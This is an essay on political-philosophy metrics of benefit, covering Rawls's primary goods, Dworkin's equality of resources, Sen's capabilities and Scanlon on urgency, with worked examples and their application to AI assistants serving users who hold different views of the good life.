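# Primary Goods and Resources as Measures of How AI Systems Benefit People

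## What it means to measure how much a person benefits

Political philosophers use primary goods and resources to measure how well off a person is. The philosopher John Rawls introduced primary goods in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) as a short list of things that are useful whatever a person wants from life, such as rights, opportunities and income. A decade later, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued for comparing people by their shares of resources. Both wanted a measure that public institutions could apply without first deciding which lives are good, because citizens of a free society disagree about that. The economist Amartya Sen objected that two people with the same holdings may be able to do very different things with them. All three were writing about states and their institutions, but the dispute now also applies to artificial intelligence. A few companies set the behaviour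 of assistants that people with many different beliefs consult about their health, work and money, and those companies need some idea of what it means for an assistant to help someone.

### Why "did this help?" needs a metric

Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant whether to leave her accounting job and open a pottery studio. It advises her to do it, and she does. A year later she has the life she wanted, but she worries about the rent and feels no happier than before. Her brother thinks craft work is a better way to live than bookkeeping, however she feels about it. She has less money and more free time. Whether the assistant helped her depends on which of these facts we count. A *metric of benefit* is the kind of fact about a person that someone uses to judge how well off that person is, or how much they have gained.

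Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, describes a wealthy man drawing up a will for his five children. One is blind, one is a playboy with expensive tastes, one hopes for a costly political career, one is a poet with humble needs, and one is a sculptor who works in expensive materials. If the father wants to leave them equal in welfare, he has to consider these differences and bequeath unequal sums. If he wants to leave them equal in resources, and they start with about the same wealth, he may well divide the money equally. He is trying to be fair in both cases, but how much each child gets depends on the metric he chooses.

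Virtually any theory of right, egalitarian or not, relies on some standard for comparing how actions and policies affect different people, as the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon observed in *Preference and urgency* (1975). The exceptions, according to the paper's 2003 reprint, are theories that start from a system of rights held to need no defense.

### Five families of answer

Hedonists measure a person's well-being by how their life feels to them. Jeremy Bentham, an early utilitarian, held that a pleasure always adds more to a life the longer or more intense it is. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*. The machine would give you whatever experiences you most value, such as that of writing a great novel, while hiding from you that you had written nothing. Nozick thought it would be a big mistake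 to plug in. *Well-Being* argues that this example alone does not refute hedonism, since a hedonist can reply that people get more pleasure out of life if they believe that things other than pleasure matter. Scanlon (1996), in *The Status of Well-Being*, gives a more ordinary example of a man who is happy only because he does not know that his seemingly devoted friends are skillfully deceiving him. Scanlon thinks the man's life is worse for him than it would be if he were equally happy with true friends.

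Desire theorists can explain that verdict. They count whether the world is the way a person wants it to be, and this man wanted friends and has none. Economists came to favour the approach partly because pleasures are hard to observe and compare, whereas people can reveal and rank their preferences. But people can want almost anything. Someone may want a distant star to contain certain elements, and their life seems no better if it does. Some desire theorists therefore count only informed desires, which rest on a full understanding of their objects and no errors of reasoning. Scanlon replies that this still counts too many desires. A well-informed admirer may want a stranger to succeed in her struggle, but the stranger's success does not make the admirer's own life better. He also doubts that the desire itself provides the reason to pursue something. If learning French would enrich my life,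 the enrichment gives me a reason to learn it, and my desire follows from that.

A third family counts objective goods, which make a life better by a standard that does not depend entirely on what the person desires. The psychologist Martin Seligman, for example, lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. Lists like this deal easily with the cases of the deceived man and the distant star. But somebody has to write the list, and others will judge a person's life by an item on it even if that person rejects the item.

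The remaining families come from political philosophy. Rawls and Dworkin measure the means that people hold. Sen measures capabilities, which are people's real opportunities to do or be certain things, such as moving about or taking part in community life. Neither approach is meant to explain what makes a life good for the person living it. Scanlon points out that one life may be much happier and more successful than another even though the two are equal on Rawls's measure or Sen's. He does not regard this as a defect, because each measure covers only the parts of a life that, according to its theory, social institutions have a responsibility to provide for.

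### Two reasons to distrust satisfaction

Two kinds of case have persuaded many theorists that satisfaction is a bad guide to what people should get, even though happiness or satisfaction seems much closer to what matters than the means people have. Dworkin acknowledges this appeal. Resources are valuable because of what they do for people, so equalising bank balances for their own sake looks like mistaking means for ends.

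One objection to making people equally satisfied concerns expensive tastes. *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice* (Cohen, 1989) quotes a passage in which Rawls imagines two people. One is content with milk, bread and beans, while the other is distraught without expensive wines and exotic dishes. Making them equally satisfied would, other things being equal, require giving the second a larger income, which rewards him for being hard to please. Most people find that unfair. Rawls explained why by saying that people are responsible for their own ends.

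Cohen accepts that the case defeats equality of welfare but denies that it supports primary goods. He compares two people who each need twice the usual resources to reach an ordinary level of welfare. One buys his food at Fortnum's, a luxury grocer in London, because he cannot be bothered to walk to the street market. The other needs kidney dialysis. Only the shopper's bill looks like an imposition on everyone else. To Cohen this suggests that the important distinction is between what people choose and what happens to them, and that one can make it without giving up on welfare altogether. This seems right, but whoever applies the measure must then find out which tastes a person chose.

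Dworkin illustrates a related weakness of self-assessment with two people, Jack and Jill, who have equal resources, similar health and similar success in their work, and who enjoy their days about equally. Jack thinks any ordinary life fully engaged in projects is valuable, while Jill thinks most such lives are failures. If they rated their own lives, Jack's score would be high and Jill's low, but nobody would take money from Jack on that account, because the scores differ only in reflecting different beliefs about value. Comparing satisfaction ratings across users with different standards risks the same error of mistaking a difference in standards for a difference in benefit.

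The other troubling case is the deprived person who wants little. *Equality of What?* (Sen, 1979) describes a disabled man who gets less out of any given income than other people do but is as contented as they are, perhaps because he is cheerful by nature, has low aspirations, or expects a reward in the afterlife. Equalising satisfaction would give him nothing extra, because he is not dissatisfied. Maximising total satisfaction may give him less than others, because money produces more satisfaction elsewhere. Sen thinks he still has needs as a disabled man that others should meet, starting with the ability to move about. The problem is worse when people have come to want little because little was available to them, which philosophers call *adapted preferences*, because the deprivation itself has produced the contentment that makes it hard to detect.

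So a satisfaction metric overstates the epicure's claim and understates the disabled man's. These cases rule out using satisfaction alone, but satisfaction may still count for something. Sen insists on this point against Rawls, arguing that one can take account of a person's pleasures and desires and also of whether they are hungry, cold or oppressed.

### Scanlon on urgency

Scanlon's 1975 paper generalises the point. He calls a standard of comparison subjective if it rests solely on the preferences of the people affected, and objective otherwise. He argues that the strength of a person's claim on others does not follow how strongly the person wants something. His example is a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. The man has a weaker claim on strangers for help with the monument than for help in getting enough to eat, even if both would burden them equally.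 Scanlon allows that the man may have some claim to help with a project he cares about so deeply, but it has less weight than a claim based on what Scanlon calls an urgent interest.

Most readers will share the intuition, but it is harder to explain, and Scanlon conceded that the reasons for using objective criteria seem "inconclusive and possibly circular". If food outranks monuments because food matters more in a human life, then somebody has already ranked the ends of life, and the devout man can fairly ask who. Scanlon's later lecture offers an answer. The measures we use in moral argument depend on ideas about what people owe to one another, so they need not match anyone's view of what matters most in their own life. The devout man can still believe that his monument is worth more than his dinner, provided he accepts that strangers, who do not share his faith, owe him less help with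 it than with food.

The policy writer Matt Bruenig (2013) points out a limit to this argument in *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*. He objects to using Scanlon's passage as a reason for giving poor people food or housing instead of cash. He argues that cash transfers are income that people are owed, and that if it is acceptable to spend a wage on a monument, it is acceptable to spend a transfer on one too. One can accept this and keep Scanlon's main point. The man may put his fair share into the monument and eat badly, but his devotion does not entitle him to a bigger share. Rawls and Dworkin wanted something close to this combination.

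### Thin standards, thick standards and neutrality

A *conception of the good* is a person's own view, religious or not, of what makes a life worth living. A *thin standard* measures benefit by the general-purpose means people have, without ranking the ends they use them for. A *thick standard* relies on a substantive account of a good life, either a theorist's or the user's own. A thin standard assumes little about the good, but it can still justify giving people a great deal. Rawls contrasted a thin theory of the good, which assumes just enough to explain why everyone would want the primary goods, with a full theory, which takes the principles of justice as given and builds on them.

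The usual reason for wanting a thin standard is neutrality between conceptions of the good, which Arneson (2003), in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, describes as an attempt to generalise the ideal of religious tolerance. The word covers several different demands. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, defines them for the state, and they carry over to any institution:

- *Neutrality of aim*: the institution does not try to make any particular conception of the good more or less successful.
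- *Neutrality of justification*: its fundamental reasons do not include a judgment about the value of any particular conception.
- *Neutrality of effect*: its policies do not in fact help one conception more than its rivals, relative to some baseline, unless it offsets the difference.

A policy can be neutral in one of these senses but not in another. Suppose legislators establish the majority's church because they expect citizens to obey a state that has the church's blessing, and take no view on whether its teachings are true. Patten notes that this policy is neutral in aim and justification, although most people would call it plainly partial. Neutrality of effect is too strict, since hardly any policy satisfies it. Even freedom of speech and religion fails the test, because dull and unpopular creeds would keep more followers if people could not leave. Patten proposes *neutrality of treatment*,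 which requires a policy to accommodate rival conceptions of the good equally. For example, a town that opens its field to any team sport treats softball and cricket equally, even if there are too few cricketers for a game.

According to Lowry's *Perfectionism for Neutralists* (2011), most prominent defenders of liberal neutrality say they mean neutrality of justification. A thin standard serves this kind of neutrality best, because one can defend counting income or literacy as a benefit without calling any way of life better than another. It cannot secure neutrality of effect, since extra money does a lot for Dworkin's sculptor and very little for a hermit.

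### One assistant, many ways of life

More than a billion people now use AI systems, and they disagree about how to live, yet the company that trains a model gives it one set of default behaviours for all its users. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020), a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, asks how anyone can choose principles for such systems in a world "full of competing conceptions of value" without some people imposing their views on others. Gabriel also asks whether a system should do what a user intends or what is good for that user.

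A metric of benefit can serve two separate purposes. A developer may use one to decide how the assistant should help the person in front of it, or to compare users, for instance to decide whose problems to fix first or whether one group is getting much less out of the product than another. Scanlon gives reasons to doubt that a single metric can do both. Philosophers commonly suppose that one notion of well-being guides a person's own choices, determines what a benefactor should promote and supplies the measure for moral argument, but he argues that no single notion does all three. People deciding how to live think about music, children or the rain forest, and seldom about their well-being as such. A friend may have good reason to help someone become a labour organiser even if the career will leave that person worse off overall. Principles of justice, however, need a public measure with clear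 boundaries, and Rawls designed his list of primary goods for such principles.

If a user devoted to the violin asks an assistant to plan her practice, the assistant would serve her badly by steering her towards whatever most increased her income and general opportunities, because she has already decided how she wants to spend her time. But the strength of her devotion is a poor reason for the developer to put her first when choosing whether to spend next year's budget on her requests or on a language in which the assistant barely works.

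## Rawls's answer: count primary goods

Rawls held that a society should arrange its institutions to benefit its worst-off members. To identify those members, he needed a measure of how well off people are. Citizens would also have to be able to check that officials had applied the measure correctly.

### The list

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a *veil of ignorance*. They do not know their class, their talents or their own conception of the good. They know they will have some plan of life, but not which one, so favouring the pious would be reckless because they may turn out to be atheists. They can still try to secure primary goods, which are the things that help with nearly any plan.

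Rawls argues that people in this position would agree on two principles. The first gives everyone the same extensive set of basic liberties. The second permits social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair opportunity to reach the better positions, and only if the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Rawls calls this last requirement the *difference principle*. Liberty has priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle, so a society may not trade away its citizens' freedom of religion for higher wages. Both principles apply to the *basic structure*, Rawls's term for a society's main institutions taken together, which deeply affect people's lives from birth.

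He gave a list of primary goods under five headings in "Social Unity and Primary Goods", an essay that Sen and Williams (1982) published in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, with a reason for including each:

- Basic liberties, such as freedom of thought, liberty of conscience, freedom of association and the political liberties. People need these to form a conception of the good, to change it, and to develop a sense of justice.
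- Freedom of movement and free choice of occupation, against a background of diverse opportunities. Without these people could not pursue their aims or act on a decision to change them.
- Powers and prerogatives of offices and positions of responsibility, which give scope to people's capacities for governing themselves and working with others.
- Income and wealth, which people can exchange for the means to a wide range of ends.
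- The social bases of self-respect, meaning those aspects of institutions that people normally need if they are to have a lively sense of their own worth.

All of these are features of institutions, or of people's positions within them. One can check whether a country guarantees liberty of conscience by looking at its laws and how officials enforce them, without examining citizens' states of mind. This is why the list includes the social bases of self-respect and not self-respect itself. A government can stop treating some of its citizens as inferior, but it cannot make them confident. For a similar reason, Rawls classed health, vigour and intelligence separately as natural primary goods, since institutions influence them without directly controlling them.

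### From what people want to what citizens need

Rawls first defined primary goods as things that a rational person wants whatever else they want. The definition rests on an account of the good that he called goodness as rationality and traced back to Aristotle. On this account, a person's good is the long-term plan of life that would be most rational for them in reasonably favourable circumstances. Such a plan schedules their activities so that they can satisfy their various desires without conflict, and no alternative open to them would be better, all things considered.

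The account places almost no limits on what the plan contains. Rawls imagines a man who earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Although we might suspect that the man is neurotic, Rawls accepts that counting grass is his good if he really enjoys this and nothing else, and there is no feasible way to change him. Even the grass counter does better with personal freedom and enough money to live on, and Rawls only needs people to agree that such goods help them carry out their plans, whatever those plans are.

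If this is a claim about what people want, however, a hermit who has no use for more than a little money is a counterexample. Rawls came to think the book had a serious weakness here. In a preface dated 1990, he wrote that he had left it unclear whether a thing counts as a primary good because of human psychology or because of a moral ideal of the person, and he settled on the moral ideal. On the revised view, citizens have two *moral powers*. One is the capacity for a sense of justice, which is the ability to honour fair terms of cooperation. The other is the capacity to form, revise and rationally pursue a conception of the good. Primary goods are what people need to develop and use these powers as free and equal citizens who cooperate over a whole life.

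Rawls compares this with how other roles determine what matters. We choose a birthday present by what our friend would like. A doctor considers what would restore the patient to health, and a teacher may consider how hard a student has worked. For questions of justice, the relevant role is that of citizen. A citizen's needs are objective in a way that desires are not, because other people can deny that something is a need, so no survey could settle the list of primary goods. Rawls doubts that everyone shares many final ends, and he thinks that any they do share might be of no use for a conception of justice.

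The revision makes the list harder to refute but also makes it depend on a particular ideal. Someone who does not regard people as free and equal, or who thinks nobody should ever revise their religion, has less reason to accept the list. Rawls admitted this. The standard still includes few claims about how people should live, but it relies on a fairly substantial view of what a citizen is.

Rawls's 1982 essay also puts the contrast with utilitarianism in symbols. He takes from the economist Kenneth Arrow a function that a utilitarian could use to compare people:

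well-being = u(x, y)

Here x describes a person's circumstances, including their goods, rights and opportunities, and y describes the person, including their abilities, desires and final ends. Rawls replaces it with

index = f(x, p)

where x now contains only the person's primary goods, and p lists the features of a free and equal citizen. He assumes that everyone has these features to a sufficient degree, so p is the same for all. Two people with the same primary goods therefore get the same index, however different their ambitions and however easily they are pleased.

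He had two objections to the utilitarian function. First, it presupposes that all citizens could agree on how to rank one another's total situations, including their aims and characters. Rawls imagines a society in which half the people value gentleness and the contemplation of nature, half enjoy risk and rivalry, and each half dislikes the other's way of life. The two halves would not rank lives the same way, but they could agree on who has more income or fewer rights. Second, the function implies that people should be willing to change their own loyalties, since changing y is one more way to raise the total. Rawls calls people who would do this "bare persons", ready to drop any conviction or attachment if they would be more satisfied without it. Arrow had misgivings too, and wrote that reducing an individual to a list of qualities seemed to deny their individuality.

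Primary goods are means to ends, not experiences. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar (2026) infer in *Artificial Persons* that these goods could benefit even an AI system without feelings, provided it could form and pursue a conception of the good. For instance, a system devoted to scientific inquiry could spend income on computing power, and that income could count as a benefit whether or not the system enjoyed the work.

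### Who answers for a person's aims

Rawls's epicure will be less satisfied than his bean-eating neighbour if the two have the same income. Rawls accepts this but denies that it is an objection. He says a critic would have to show that it is unreasonable to hold the epicure responsible for his preferences, which seems to treat people as passive carriers of desires. People with cheaper tastes have presumably adjusted them over the years to the income they could expect. It would be unfair to give them less now to spare others the consequences of their own lack of foresight or self-discipline.

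He generalises this into a *social division of responsibility*. Citizens are collectively responsible for maintaining equal liberties and fair opportunity and for giving everyone a fair share of the other primary goods. Individuals and associations are responsible for fitting their aims to the share they can expect. Once society has done its part, it does not consider how much satisfaction anyone gets from their share. "Desires and wants, however intense, are not by themselves reasons in matters of justice," Rawls writes. He points out that we already accept this about religion, where the strength of a person's conviction gives them no right to suppress another's worship.

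The religious case also shows what could go wrong without such a division. *Justice as Fairness* (Rawls 2001), a late restatement of the theory, describes some citizens who believe they have a duty to go on pilgrimages or build magnificent cathedrals, and others whose faith requires few material resources. If the state tried to make religious liberty equally valuable to everybody, it would have to give more public money to the cathedral builders. Rawls expects this would lead to deep religious controversy, if not civil strife. Scanlon's monument builder supports the same conclusion, but Scanlon is concerned with what strangers owe the man rather than with Rawls's question of what arrangement rival believers could live under together.

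The division is plausible only if people can revise their aims. Rawls assumes they can, as part of their power to form and revise a conception of the good. He also assumes that people have physical and mental capacities within a normal range, which leaves out many disabled people, and Sen's main objection builds on this omission. Where these assumptions hold, the argument seems strong to me, though stronger for a taste in wine than for a faith someone grew up in.

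In *Rawls, Responsibility, and Distributive Justice*, Arneson describes a different weakness. Rawls wants society to correct for unequal starting points and leave people to live with the results of their choices, but income depends on both. Arneson asks us to imagine someone like Alfred Doolittle, the dustman in Shaw's *Pygmalion* who cheerfully calls himself one of the undeserving poor. This person is talented, charming and firmly committed to leisure. He lives well on a low income, yet a measure of income groups him with people who can barely find marginal employment. Others earn more than the average only because they have worked unusually hard to make up for a bad start.

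Rawls responded by proposing to count leisure as a primary good, so that people who choose not to work would be treated as already holding a larger share. Arneson thinks the main problem remains, because the measure still mixes luck with choice. He considers instead measuring each person at the start of adulthood, by the primary goods they could expect if they chose the available plan that would bring them the most. This would separate luck from choice in theory, but someone would have to estimate what every eighteen-year-old could earn. Rawls doubted that anyone could measure native talents, which is partly why he rejected taxing them. A public body can check a person's income far more easily than their potential, so I think Rawls has the better measure in practice, even though it will sometimes treat someone like Doolittle too generously.

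### How to add up several goods

Even with the right list of primary goods, one still has to combine them. In *The Indexing Problem*, the philosopher Wolff (2022) explains when this becomes difficult. If one arrangement would give people at least as much of every primary good as another, and more of at least one, it is clearly preferable. If it would give them more opportunity but less wealth, comparing the two arrangements requires an *index*, a rule that combines the amounts of several goods into a single ranking.

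Say Ann has an income of 30 thousand and powers of office that we score at 2, while Ben has an income of 20 thousand and powers that we score at 4. Suppose the index is income in thousands plus w times powers, where w is the weight we give to powers.

- Ann's index is 30 + 2w.
- Ben's index is 20 + 4w.

The two are equal when w = 5. If w is 3, Ann scores 36 and Ben 32, so Ben is worse off. If w is 8, Ann scores 46 and Ben 52, so Ann is worse off. A society that followed the difference principle would have to improve Ben's position in the first case and Ann's in the second, and we can't work out what w should be from the idea of an all-purpose means. Arrow complained in 1973 that weighing the goods against each other was in principle as hard as comparing people's well-being, which Rawls had introduced primary goods to avoid.

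Rawls had already tried to show that the problem is smaller than it looks. Under his principles, everyone has the same basic liberties and a fair opportunity, so citizens differ mainly in authority, income and wealth. He also needs an index only for the least advantaged group, because the difference principle requires us to identify who is worst off, not to measure how far below the others they are. People in better positions often have more of every good that varies, and then we can rank them above the bottom group without weighting the goods. To set weights for the bottom group, Rawls would ask which combination of goods a typical member would rationally prefer, which he admits relies on intuitive estimates.

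In practice he goes further and uses income and wealth alone, on the assumption that people with more authority are generally better off in other respects too. The least advantaged might then be everyone with about the income of an unskilled worker or less, or everyone with less than half the median. The assumption fails for Ann and Ben, and such failures can matter for larger questions. In his 1982 essay, Rawls concedes that comparing income and wealth presumably cannot settle whether a property-owning democracy is more just than democratic socialism, since that dispute depends partly on how much authority at work is worth.

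One might hope to get rid of the arbitrary weight by letting people decide for themselves how much each good matters to them. Several results in social choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine rankings, stand in the way. The economist Charles Plott published an impossibility result for Rawls's theory in 1978, and the philosopher Allan Gibbard followed a year later. The basic conflict takes only a few lines to show. Suppose that Ann values one more level of power as much as 3 units of income, while Ben values it as much as 15. No single w can respect both of them, so let the index vary from person to person, and require just two things of it. If someone prefers one set of holdings to another, they are better off with it. If one person has at least as much of each good as another and more of one, that person is better off. Then:

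1. Ann with (30, 2) is better off than Ann with (20, 4), because she prefers it.
2. Ann with (20, 4) is better off than Ben with (20, 3), because she has the same income and more power.
3. Ben with (20, 3) is better off than Ben with (31, 2), because he prefers it.
4. Ben with (31, 2) is better off than Ann with (30, 2), because he has more income and the same power.

Together, these steps imply that Ann with (30, 2) is better off than herself, so no index can satisfy both requirements for people whose tastes differ in this way.

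Gibbard also showed that the income-only version of the difference principle conflicts with the *Pareto principle*, by which an arrangement that everyone prefers is better. Suppose one arrangement would give everybody (20, 4) and another (21, 1). If people would rather have a say in how things are run than a little extra money, they all prefer (20, 4), but a society that counted only income would have to choose (21, 1). *Disparate Goods and Rawls' Difference Principle* (Gibbard 1979) proposes doing without an index. Gibbard judges that Rawls gives no adequate directions for constructing one, and instead proposes a partial ordering of people's prospects for opportunities. A partial ordering avoids false precision by leaving some pairs unranked, but it may leave it unclear who is worst off.

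Dropping the demand to follow each person's preferences does not make a good index easy to find either. If the index only ranks holdings and must be consistent with the rest of Rawls's analysis, the remaining rules are very crude. They give some goods far more importance than others, for example by letting income decide every comparison and using powers of office only to break ties. Under that rule, Ben would be worse off than Ann if he earned a pound less than she did, even if he ran the country. Rawls gives liberty this kind of priority over income, which many people find plausible, but few would accept giving income the same priority over authority.

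In 1990, Arneson turned the difficulty into a dilemma, which *Social choice and the indexing dilemma* (Fleurbaey, 2006) examines. If everyone's index uses the same weights, people with unusual priorities can complain that someone else's conception of the good decides how well off they are. If each person's index follows their own preferences, Rawls seems to be measuring preference satisfaction after all. Fleurbaey proves that the second option has a further problem. Only one index rates two bundles as equal whenever their holder likes them equally, uses people's preference rankings but not the intensity of their preferences, and ignores how satisfied they would be with any other bundle. That index rates everyone who has anything at all as equally well off.

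His way out is to let the index take account of how people rank bundles they do not have. For instance, one could ask what income, combined with a standard level of powers, each person would find just as good as their present holdings. With the standard level at 3, Ann's (30, 2) is worth an income of 27 to her and Ben's (20, 4) is worth 35 to him, so Ann is worse off. This method doesn't require measuring happiness or declaring one plan of life superior. But with the standard level at 4, the figures are 24 and 20, and Ben is worse off. The ranking now depends on an arbitrary choice of standard level instead of an arbitrary weight. The method can also rank Ben below Ann when he has the same powers and more income, because he wants more power so badly. Rawls could hardly welcome that, since Ben's claim would grow with his craving for office, much as the epicure's grew with his craving for wine.

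Rawls did not regard the conflict with the Pareto principle as serious, because that principle has only a subordinate place in his theory. According to Fleurbaey, Rawls granted that an index of primary goods might look like ad hoc patchwork to an economist, but answered that he was trying to solve citizens' practical problem of finding a standard they can all use in public, not to measure a psychological quantity. Citizens need to settle only the general form of the index and the priority of liberty at the outset. Legislators can set the weights later, when they know more about their society.

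I think this reply answers the mathematical objection, but someone in Ben's position may still have to accept a weight that he thinks is wrong. How often this matters depends on how much people differ. If everyone's weight for powers, including Ben's, lay between 2 and 4, they would all agree that (20, 4) is worse than (30, 2), and nobody would have to choose an exact figure. Sen argued more generally that the more people's rankings overlap, the easier it is to find an agreed index. Rawls agreed, and accepted that the index problem has no solution unless citizens' plans require roughly the same kinds of primary goods.

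### Does the list favour some ways of life?

Those plans may not be so similar. Thomas Nagel argued in a 1973 review that primary goods are not equally valuable for all conceptions of the good, and that Rawls's theory has a strong individualistic bias. Income and personal liberty greatly help someone who wants to start a business or live unconventionally. They do less for someone who wants to live in a village where everybody keeps the same holy days, because that person mainly needs the neighbours to keep them too. The people behind the veil of ignorance are supposed to choose fairly for everyone, but if they choose by primary goods, they favour the entrepreneur over the villager. Adina Schwartz made a related argument in the same year on behalf of a socialist who believes that a good life consists in fulfilling work and that more than a modest amount of wealth would interfere with such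 a life.

*A Theory of Justice* replies to people who do not want more money that nobody has to accept it. This answers the hermit, who can give his share away, but it is a much weaker reply to Schwartz's socialist, who would still have to live in a society shaped by the pursuit of wealth.

Rawls gave a longer answer in *Justice as Fairness*, where he concedes that any principles of justice will encourage some ways of life and discourage others. Some conceptions of the good conflict with justice directly, such as those that require the degradation of people of another race. Others are permissible but fail to attract followers under free institutions. A religion that can survive only by controlling the state and practising effective intolerance will disappear from a just society, or last only in small groups. Following Isaiah Berlin, Rawls holds that every social world involves loss, because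 no one society can accommodate the full range of genuine values. He says we may regret what disappears, and that it is too optimistic to suppose that only unworthy ways of life die out. But because some loss is unavoidable, the failure of some ways of life is not in itself evidence of bias or injustice.

Rawls gives up neutrality of effect, but he still distinguishes ordinary loss from unjust bias. A liberal society would be unjustly biased if, for example, unjust conditions led to only individualistic ways of life enduring in it, or to their dominating so completely that religious and communal associations could not flourish. He finds history reassuring, since many communities with distinctive traditions have kept their members over generations in democratic countries.

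He applies the same reasoning to religious sects that want to keep apart from the modern world. The state may require their children to learn that they have liberty of conscience and that leaving the faith is not a crime, and to get an education that will let them support themselves. But it must not try to make them independent-minded individualists. Rawls admits that some children who learn about their rights will become more individualist anyway, and that people may have to accept this, often with regret.

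This is a good answer to anyone who expects a just society to preserve every way of life, but it is less satisfying as an answer to Nagel, who objected to the measure itself. Rawls calls the decline of a communal way of life unjust only if unjust conditions caused it, and he says that the only criterion for how much room such lives deserve is a reasonable political conception of justice. But his own conception defines a fair share in terms of primary goods. If a farming commune loses its young people to the cities because money and a free choice of career are worth more there, Rawls can express sympathy, but by his principles the commune has received its fair share.

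## Dworkin's answer: equal shares of resources, with insurance against bad luck

Rawls left legislators to choose the weights in his index and set serious disability aside. Dworkin tried to deal with both by imagining a market. In the second of his two 1981 papers, he asks what people would own if they had all bid for the world's goods with the same amount of money, and what insurance they would have bought if they had all faced the same risks. In the first, he argues that equal welfare would be the wrong aim even if someone could measure welfare perfectly.

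### The case against equal welfare

Dworkin objects to desire theories of welfare because people want many things besides a good life for themselves. A bigot, for example, wants other races to have less than his own. A government that aimed to satisfy everyone equally would have to compensate him if it refused to arrange this. Almost everyone would exclude bigotry from the calculation, but counting benevolence is also a problem, because officials would have to give more to selfish people, who get no satisfaction from seeing poverty fall. Dworkin concludes that officials should ignore all political preferences, at least where citizens disagree.

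Dworkin then excludes hopes about the wider world from the measure of welfare. Charles cares about little except that no species should die out, and he is desolate when a useful government dam wipes out a small fish, the snail darter. Charles had a right to vote and to argue against the dam, but he has no right to the vast sum of public money it would take to bring his satisfaction back up to the average.

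That leaves people's success in their own lives, which some value much more than others do. A man of modest talents may choose modest goals because succeeding at something matters to him, while a woman may choose almost impossible goals because she wants the challenge. To give them equal chances of success, officials would presumably have to give her far more money than him, even though she cares less about success than he does. Dworkin makes the same complaint about equal enjoyment. Two scholars may both value creative work, but one may gladly give up more pleasure for it than the other would.

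A defender of equal welfare could instead compare how well each person's life goes overall, by that person's own standards. Raw ratings won't work for this, since Jack's and Jill's differ only because Jill is harder to impress. Dworkin thinks the relevant comparison is how much each person can reasonably regret. People can reasonably regret lacking normal powers or not getting the share they were entitled to, but not missing out on Methuselah's lifespan or on the life they would have had with an unfairly large share of the world's wealth. Measuring regret therefore requires already knowing what a fair share is. Suppose officials decide that equal shares are fair, and Jill still has more to regret than Jack. If they move money from Jack to Jill, they leave him with less than the share they called fair.

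This is a good argument against using welfare to define fair shares, but a weaker one for ignoring welfare altogether. Dworkin allows that comparing how fulfilled people are has some place in discussions of equality.

### An auction with two bidders

Dworkin imagines shipwrecked people on an uninhabited island who want to divide everything on it equally. Each gets the same number of clamshells to bid with, and an auctioneer adjusts the prices until everything sells and nobody wants to run the auction again. The division then passes the *envy test*, which means no one would prefer somebody else's bundle of goods to their own. The test concerns these preferences, not feelings of envy. The economists Duncan Foley and Hal Varian developed the idea before Dworkin, according to an *Editors' Note* to an essay by Varian.

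In a simple example, Adrian and Bruce each have 100 clamshells to spend on an island's 10 plots of land and 20 bottles of wine. Adrian wants to farm, so he spends 80 on land and 20 on wine. Bruce does the reverse. Together they spend 100 on land and 100 on wine, so a plot costs 10 and a bottle costs 5. Adrian gets 8 plots and 4 bottles, and Bruce gets 2 plots and 16 bottles. Neither envies the other, because each could have bought the other's bundle for 100 clamshells and chose not to.

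Suppose Bruce takes up farming and also spends 80 on land and 20 on wine. A plot now costs 16 and a bottle costs 2, so each man gets 5 plots and 10 bottles. Adrian has lost 3 plots, although his tastes and his clamshells have not changed. He gets less land because Bruce, who used to lose little when Adrian took most of it, now wants to farm it too. Dworkin says, in a passage that Mises Wire quotes, that the true measure of the resources society devotes to one person's life is "fixed by asking how important, in fact, that resource is for others". Economists call this an *opportunity cost*, the value of what someone gives up when a good goes to one use instead of another.

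Giving each man 5 plots and 10 bottles from the start would also pass the envy test, since nobody prefers an identical bundle, but in the first case both men would have liked it less than what they bought. The result would be worse if the auctioneer first traded all the land to a passing ship for wine. The two men could then have equal piles of bottles and no envy, but Adrian could not farm at all. Williams and Otsuka, in *Equality, Ambition and Insurance*, explain that this is why Dworkin wants more than an absence of envy. He adds a *principle of abstraction*, under which people should be free to do as they wish with resources unless a restriction is needed to protect people and property or to correct a market failure. So the auctioneer should sell land in the smallest lots that anyone asks for. If the lots were big enough for a stadium, someone who only wanted a tennis court would have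 to bid for land he had no use for, whereas stadium builders can always buy several small lots.

Even a well-run auction may leave open what counts as equal. Pomona College's *Dworkin on equality* (2014), a set of course notes, describes a class exercise in which two sets of prices both passed the envy test. To construct a similar case, suppose the island has 12 plots and one boat. Adrian would give up 9 plots for the boat, and Bruce would give up 2.

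- If the boat costs 80 and a plot costs 10, Adrian buys the boat and 2 plots, and Bruce buys 10 plots.
- If the boat costs 50 and a plot costs 12.5, Adrian buys the boat and 4 plots, and Bruce buys 8 plots.

Everything sells in both cases and nobody would swap, so the envy test gives no reason to prefer either set of prices, though Adrian would much rather have the second and Bruce the first. Bruce also has a motive to bluff. If he pretended to want the boat, he might push its price from 50 to 80 and end up with two more plots. With thousands of bidders, no one could move prices much, so both problems would usually shrink.

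### Which luck people have to live with

The castaways will not stay equal in wealth for long. If Adrian farms hard for five years while Bruce plays tennis, Adrian will be richer, but Dworkin does not count this as an inequality of resources. The envy test applies to the whole package of work and goods, and Bruce could have had Adrian's package if he had wanted it. Inequality becomes a problem when it results from bad luck, such as a storm that destroys one farm and misses the next.

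Dworkin separates two kinds of luck. *Option luck* is how a deliberate gamble turns out, where a person accepts a risk they should have anticipated and could have declined. *Brute luck* is how all other risks turn out. Pomona College's *Dworkin's Auction* (2023) gives the example of two people who play the same casino game, where one wins and the other loses. They are still equal, because each had the same money and took the same bet. Insurance extends this reasoning to misfortunes that nobody chooses. If a man spends his money on a trip instead of insuring his house, and an earthquake destroys the house, he has lost a gamble. He may wish he had his insured neighbour's house, but he could have bought the same protection.

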